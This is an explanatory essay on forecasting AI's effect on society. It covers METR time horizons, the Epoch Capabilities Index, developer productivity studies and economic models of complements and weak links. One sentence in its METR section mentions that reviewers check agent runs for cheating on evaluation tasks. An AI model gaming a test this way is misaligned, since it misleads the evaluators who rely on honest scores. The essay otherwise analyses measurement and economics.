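# Forecasting AI's effect on society: the limits of capability curves and the case for including physical and social constraints

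## What is a capability curve, and how is it used to predict AI's effect on society?

A capability curve shows how a measure of AI models' abilities, such as a test score or the length of task they can finish, changes over time. Researchers plot each new model by its release date, fit a trend through the points and extend it. Many forecasts about AI and jobs, science or national security start from such a curve, partly because anyone can check whether the next model fits the trend. Critics object that the curve leaves out the chips, electricity, organisations, rules and distribution of access that determine how a capability affects society.

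METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, each publish a capability curve that is often cited.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) meant in the real world. Time horizons are expressed in hours of human work, which is at least a familiar unit.

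According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, or an expert estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then connects a model to tools, which makes it an "agent" that can act over many steps, and runs it six times on every task. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

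Next comes the fit. For each model METR estimates a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Solving for 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/b), which is always shorter than h, and much shorter when b is small.

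The choice of success rate affects both the length of a model's horizon and how fast horizons appear to grow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the values are 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew about 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon about 1.4-fold. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), but the 80% horizon is more relevant to somebody who wants to hand over work without checking it.

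A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

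The headline number is the doubling time. If the horizon today is H and it doubles every D months, a straight extrapolation gives H × 2^(m/D) after m months. METR's first estimate of D, in 2025, was about seven months for the period since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, where the old tasks had given 165. Counting only from 2024, the figure was 89 days. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that March, so the January values are slightly out of date.)

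The forecast depends heavily on which period of data the forecaster uses to draw the line. A 16-hour horizon must double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. That would take about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, 15 months if it doubles every 131 days, and 10 months if it doubles every 89 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time, which sets the slope of the trend, changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 131-day doubling time, that is equivalent to about five months of progress, which is tolerable for most purposes.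 The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. So some of the models' rapid progress on short tasks may be a poor guide to how fast they will progress on longer ones.

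METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original tasks as one second to 16 hours. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the estimate falls beyond the range of the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

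METR added the warning to the chart on 8 May 2026, together with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. As of early October, that was still the last logged addition. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, up from a few seconds for early 2020 models.

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding.

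### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, which puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. But a score on the index has no everyday meaning, so nobody can infer from a ten-point gain what more a model could do for a hospital.

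Epoch AI finds that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian trade press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that progress has accelerated.

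A larger estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Scores on the company's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which is how Naam explains much of Anthropic's gain in the public record.

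Forecasters also convert ECI scores into time horizons. Among the models that METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which closely matches METR's figure of 131 days. This conversion lets people estimate horizons that METR cannot measure directly. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the rule of thumb comes from shorter tasks, and applying it beyond 16 hours assumes that the same relationship continues to hold, which would have to be established by testing longer tasks.

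### From the curve to a forecast about society

Neither curve measures anything about society. To get from the line to a claim about employment or economic growth, a forecaster has to assume four things:

1. The trend continues.
2. The score reflects real ability.
3. People deploy the ability, that is, put it into products and workflows that others use.
4. Deployment changes society on the scale and at the speed the forecast claims.

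People who share the chart seldom spell out the assumptions between the first and the last. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how screenshots of it circulate among engineers and businesspeople with the suggestion, often explicit, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

The trend's past shape cannot show whether it will continue. METR finds that an exponential fits its original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it rejects a logistic curve, which flattens at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. It also points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Any reason to expect the trend to change has to come from other evidence. The forum commentary *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace should slow once reinforcement learning,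 a training method based on trial and reward, takes up a sizable part of spending on computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers a slowdown, a steady pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible through 2030.

Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too low. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, grants that trend lines work well for tasks that models already do passably, but argues that they miss tasks that models cannot yet do at all. He mainly criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, about 20% of tasks by wage bill are exposed to language models, and automation is cost-effective for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on each raises productivity on those tasks by 17.6%,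 for an overall gain of 0.8%. The estimate accounts for cost and the limits of adoption, but it holds the range of exposed tasks fixed, and Erdil thinks most of the future gains lie outside that range. He is surely right that a ten-year forecast should not assume AI's abilities will stay the same, though his alternative, reasoning from the computing power of the human brain, relies on very rough quantities.

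Company data already show the gap between scores and real ability. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but the success rate is still far lower than a 50% horizon of many hours on METR's tasks would suggest. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that its time estimates fit a newly hired contractor better than someone who knows the project.

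*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to start from a capability curve and forecast AI's effects all the way to society. They extend the growth in coding ability until AI can do the programming at a leading AI company. In the scenario, these automated programmers speed up AI research, which leads to systems that outperform human experts, and governments and economies have to respond within months. Naam reports that the original chart, on a METR-style scale, had models doing tasks that last months by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. The group has since graded the scenario's early predictions.

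The first users who matter in the scenario are the AI company's own researchers, so the early acceleration does not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also accounted for chips, publishing a separate forecast of how much computing power would exist and who would control it. The objection about missing constraints applies to a capability curve used alone, which is how most people encounter the METR chart.

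### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Forecasters often misunderstand each other because they are predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three of them. The first is capability, which exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows include the capability. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

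Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They can both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first such system will exist, while the economist is predicting when labour statistics will show a major change. Adoption could take the fifteen years in between.

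It is unclear how long the interval will be. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because software spreads through existing cloud services. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment. But a large number of users is evidence only of deployment. Firms may not yet have reorganised work around the tool, which is what took the factories so long.

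Sarma and colleagues' other example is weaker. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment in one place, but in another they attribute the 69-year gap to how the question was worded. If the wording explains the gap, the gap isn't evidence of how long deployment takes.

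The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND text from outlines by human researchers, who checked the citations and revised the drafts. The researchers report that the drafts sometimes cited nonexistent papers or conflated distinct concepts, and that they corrected such errors. The logic of the three-way distinction doesn't depend on who drafted it.

### What the curve leaves out

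The objection to forecasting from a capability curve alone has four parts: computing power, energy, institutions and distribution.

Developers need computing power to build a model (training compute) and every time somebody runs it (inference compute). METR can estimate a model's horizon from about a thousand runs, but using the same ability across a profession means running the model all day for millions of people. Even one person can use a lot of inference compute. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

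Chips need electricity, so a data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators. Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

Institutions are the organisations, professions and regulators that decide whether anyone may use an AI system, who checks its output and who is responsible for its mistakes. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for including institutions in forecasts of AI's effect on society.

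Distribution is about who gets access to AI and who gains from it. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to an estimate by Bengio and colleagues. The height of a capability curve depends on the best model in the world, regardless of how many people can use it.

Economists call inputs like these complements, meaning that one makes another more productive, as electricity does for chips or human review does for AI-written code. When complements are in short supply, one of them usually becomes the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits the result. Adding more of any other input then changes little.

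If a software team's model drafts 10 changes a day and its engineers can review 12, a better model means more finished work. If the model drafts 100, the team ships only 12, and further improvements in drafting add nothing until the engineers review faster, the firm hires more of them, or it trusts a machine to do the reviewing.

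## Does a higher score mean that more useful work gets done?

A higher score usually means that a model can do more, but useful work grows much less than the score. The best evidence comes from software development. Developers who adopt interactive AI agents write about eight times as much code but release only about a fifth more software. Part of the shortfall arises in the work around the code, such as the reviewing that held back the software team in the example above. The rest has to do with the scores themselves, because test tasks are cleaner than real ones, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and scores have no natural unit.

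### Test tasks are cleaner than real ones

A computer has to be able to set and grade a benchmark task many times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this makes benchmarks less realistic. The tasks are typically self-contained and need little knowledge of what came before, and automatic grading misses many abilities that matter in practice.

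The same researchers found preliminary evidence of the difference when they tried autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on changes to established open-source projects. The agents could often write the core of a change correctly, but they typically left out documentation, important tests or required formatting. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count such a change as a success, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

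A score on one kind of work is also a poor guide to performance on another. In 2025 METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Even if both horizons double every 131 days, computer use lags by about two years, so a forecast of clerical work based on the software curve could be too early by that much.

### A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs

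METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same tasks, so the two can be compared directly for a single model. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 70 minutes.

Those two values also fix the slope of the model's success curve (b in the formula given earlier) at about 0.6. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

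t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

For Opus 4.6, this comes to about 18 minutes at 90%, 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and the 12-hour figure is itself very uncertain. Even so, a model that can sometimes do a day and a half of skilled work is clearly dependable only on much shorter tasks.

Whether handing a task to an agent saves time depends partly on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so handing over the task saves time only when c is less than pT. For an eight-hour task and a 50% success rate, checking has to take less than four hours. That is easy when tests can show whether a program works. A lawyer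 checking a memo on an unfamiliar point may have to repeat most of the research, and a mistake she misses can do far more harm than the loss of eight hours. The chance of success also falls as jobs get longer. If a job has ten steps, the agent succeeds at each 80% of the time and nobody repairs its errors, it completes the whole job about 11% of the time, assuming that the failures are independent.

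### AI capability has no good y-axis

Anybody who talks about the slope of a capability curve, or about progress speeding up, assumes that equal differences in score are equal differences in capability, just as ten degrees is the same difference anywhere on a temperature scale. The objection is that every available measure of AI is closer to an exam mark. If a student's mark rises from 40 to 60 one year and from 60 to 80 the next, she has improved twice, but nobody can tell from the marks whether she improved by the same amount each time, since the last 20 marks may be much harder to get.

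The Epoch Capabilities Index looks like an exception, since it puts all models on one scale. It does so with the equation

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function. With a set to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those distances come from the choice of σ. Other S-shaped functions can fit the same scores about as well. They would rank the models in nearly the same order but space them differently.

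Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but the hours measure how long people take, and that time rises very steeply as tasks get harder. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in a model's plain success score corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon, so steady progress in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than double the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. If the horizon were a direct measure of ability, that single version update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

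The objection is right about distances on the axis, and anyone who claims that AI has become "twice as capable" should explain what has doubled. But it applies much less to rankings. It is also not a problem when a forecaster predicts something with its own unit, such as hours saved or programs released, because researchers can measure those directly.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

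Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

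Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6), so the mistake was specifically about AI. Economists and machine learning experts did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

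The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not inflate their productivity by choosing easier work or splitting the same work into more pieces. The trial's weakness is its narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, the developers knew them very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company support this warning. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 4,867 developers from those trials and found that a tool that suggests code as people type raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. But they counted tasks, and that count can rise if people split their work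 into smaller pieces.

By August 2025, METR had started a second trial with newer AI tools, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long the tasks took.

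METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. People who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long any single task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate.

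*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If developers mainly withheld tasks like these from the experiment, as they told METR, the 6% average is too low. But 12% is still a modest gain on the favourable tasks that remained, and it does not support the very large speedups that some developers reported.

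### One company's attempt to double its output

Observational studies can follow more people for longer, but they give weaker evidence about cause. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review, and merging it makes it part of the product.

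The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers at the company in the same calendar month. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46.

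Even that figure is uncertain. In the simplest version of their model, the average effect of adoption is 42%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the data cannot show whether it is true.

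The evidence here mostly suggests that engineers did not inflate the number, although a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

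He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that undo earlier ones did not rise. Both figures are weaker evidence that quality held up than they seem, because the review process had changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when fewer people examine what they merge. The count of reversals includes mistakes that somebody notices soon, but not code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that.

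The stable merge rate may also be specific to a company whose engineers review each other's work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, cite reports that AI-generated pull requests are merged less often than human ones. In their own analysis of 40,214 pull requests, the submitter's characteristics best predicted whether a pull request was merged.

He and his colleagues regard their case as close to an upper bound because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits the slowdown METR found on large, mature projects.

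### From written code to released software

A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, from the lines they wrote to the versions they released. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table gives the change in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

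| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | no estimate |

The paper's headline result, which adds up the effects of each generation of tools, is a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. Only the commit total includes autonomous agents, because they cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, the increases are about 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that remains at the later stages.

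The estimate for releases is also the least reliable, because it excludes the majority of developers, who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. Among the interactive tools, Claude Code users released 29% more, while the effects for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The difference may come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

Developers often try a new tool just as they are getting busy, which could make any tool look productive. To deal with this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. They also ran the same analysis on two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of 23%. The 109% effect for interactive agents is too large to be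 explained by a busy period alone. The study covers only public projects, so it cannot show what happened to software that companies build for their own use.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new applications never attracts even a modest number of users. Many may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data fit both explanations.

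### Can a noisy measure still track real progress?

Defenders of capability curves can accept most of this. A score can help a forecaster even if it doesn't equal useful work, as long as usefulness tends to rise with the score and somebody estimates by how much.

There is fairly good evidence that more useful work gets done as scores rise. The 16 developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten of them who returned for the second trial, with newer tools, took 18% less time. The two groups are not quite the same and the intervals overlap slightly, so chance could explain much of the change, but the known bias in the second trial makes AI look less helpful than it was. Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence from developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were current,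 then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. There was no such rise among people who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same.

He and his colleagues could not confirm that better models were the cause. In their company, output grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and when they tested the effect of model releases, an invented release in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones. If practice explains most of the gain, some of the apparent benefit of better models comes from people learning to use the tools, and those gains would continue for a while even if models stopped improving.

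The capability curve is a poor guide to the size of productivity gains. At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons roughly triple in the seven months between METR's two trials. Over that interval, METR's estimate of the time a task takes with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31%, equivalent to working about 1.5 times as fast. This comparison is rough because it sets all 16 original developers against the ten who came back. The same doubling time implies a sevenfold increase in horizons between the middle of the first trial, in spring 2025, and the end of He and colleagues' data a year later. Field studies are therefore likely to describe old models by the time people cite them. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about AI at work today, and the same will soon be true of the 30% figure for releases, which comes from developers who adopted their tools by the end of 2025.

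Forecasters who want a current figure have to estimate it from something that companies report sooner. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, did this using Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and his calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. One reason to doubt that assumption is that, in the GitHub data, lines of code rose almost seven times as much as commits in percentage terms with interactive agents. Line count is therefore probably the measure that AI inflates most.

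## Why can one slow input hold back the whole?

When AI sped up coding, the slower human work around it limited the increase in software releases. Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to this reasoning.

### A formula for production with complements

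A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. In the constant-elasticity version,

Y = [Σ aᵢ xᵢ^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and aᵢ is the weight of that task. Σ is the sum over all tasks, and the weights add up to 1. The exponent r determines how well the tasks can replace one another. The elasticity of substitution is E = 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 0.5, if the price of one input rises 10% relative to another, firms use about 5% less of it relative to the other. When r is negative, E is below 1 and the tasks are complements. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches zero it approaches a weighted product of the tasks, with an elasticity of 1.

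Suppose output depends on two tasks of equal weight and one unit of each gets done, so output is 1. A new machine then makes the first task ten times faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives the result for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Output when the first task is 10 times faster | Highest possible output | First task's share of the value of output |
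|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 76% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot more than double, however fast the first task becomes. The tenfold improvement delivered most of that gain. If the machine then went from 10 to 1,000 times faster, a capability curve would show a hundredfold improvement, but output would rise by only 10%.

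### Baumol's cost disease

At an elasticity of 0.5, doing ten times as much of the first task cuts its share of the value of output from 50% to 9%. The task becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total, and most of their spending goes to the task that has not improved.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. The standard example is a string quartet, which needs four musicians today just as it did in Schubert's time. The musicians' pay still has to keep up with what they could earn in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As the slow sectors take up a larger share of the economy, their growth rate has more effect on the economy's overall growth rate.

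In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model of automation around this effect. In it, people produce each good until machines take over. Automating more goods raises the machines' share of the economy, but the falling prices of already automated goods reduce it. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth stays steady and automated goods settle at about a third of GDP. Workers still earn the other two thirds for doing a shrinking set of tasks.

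Economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, even though computers have become about a hundred billion times faster. Power stations, which are also essential, have improved only modestly because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

A slow input can also hold back research. If some research tasks still need people, and steady growth requires ever more research effort, a single round of automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If machines can do every research task, growth can accelerate without limit, but only if new ideas do not become too hard to find.

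### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, one of the model's three creators, calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

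Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(E/(1 − E))

Software is about 2% of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2% larger. At their preferred value of 0.3, it would add less than 1%. They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they estimate at half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by just under a fifth, about as much as in nine years of ordinary 2% growth.

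Their preliminary draft also simulates how growth changes as automation spreads. In a simulation based on the history of American business, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. A second simulation assumes that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, with machines improving 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Weak links that are eventually automated only delay this outcome.

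The faster simulation starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe today's economy well. Some people think even this simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes a figure of 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner.

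It may be a long time before growth statistics show whether machines will eventually do every task. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of the tasks forever.

The historical evidence behind the simulations is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

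### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu's much-cited estimate is also small, but not mainly because of weak links. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that the economy's gain from many small improvements is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. The working paper of the same title uses this method to estimate that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, would rise by at most 0.66% over ten years.

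For improvements this small, the elasticity has little effect on the overall gain. Erdil's reconstruction uses a 17.6% gain on 4.6% of tasks. With those figures, the constant-elasticity formula gives an overall gain of 0.69% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.78% at an elasticity of 2. The result depends mainly on the assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect within ten years and how much it will save on each.

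Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he argues that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while harder tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from.

According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points, whereas his estimate implies less than 0.1. Acemoglu's forecast is best read as conditional on AI's reach and savings staying close to what the early studies found.

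### The broad sceptical case

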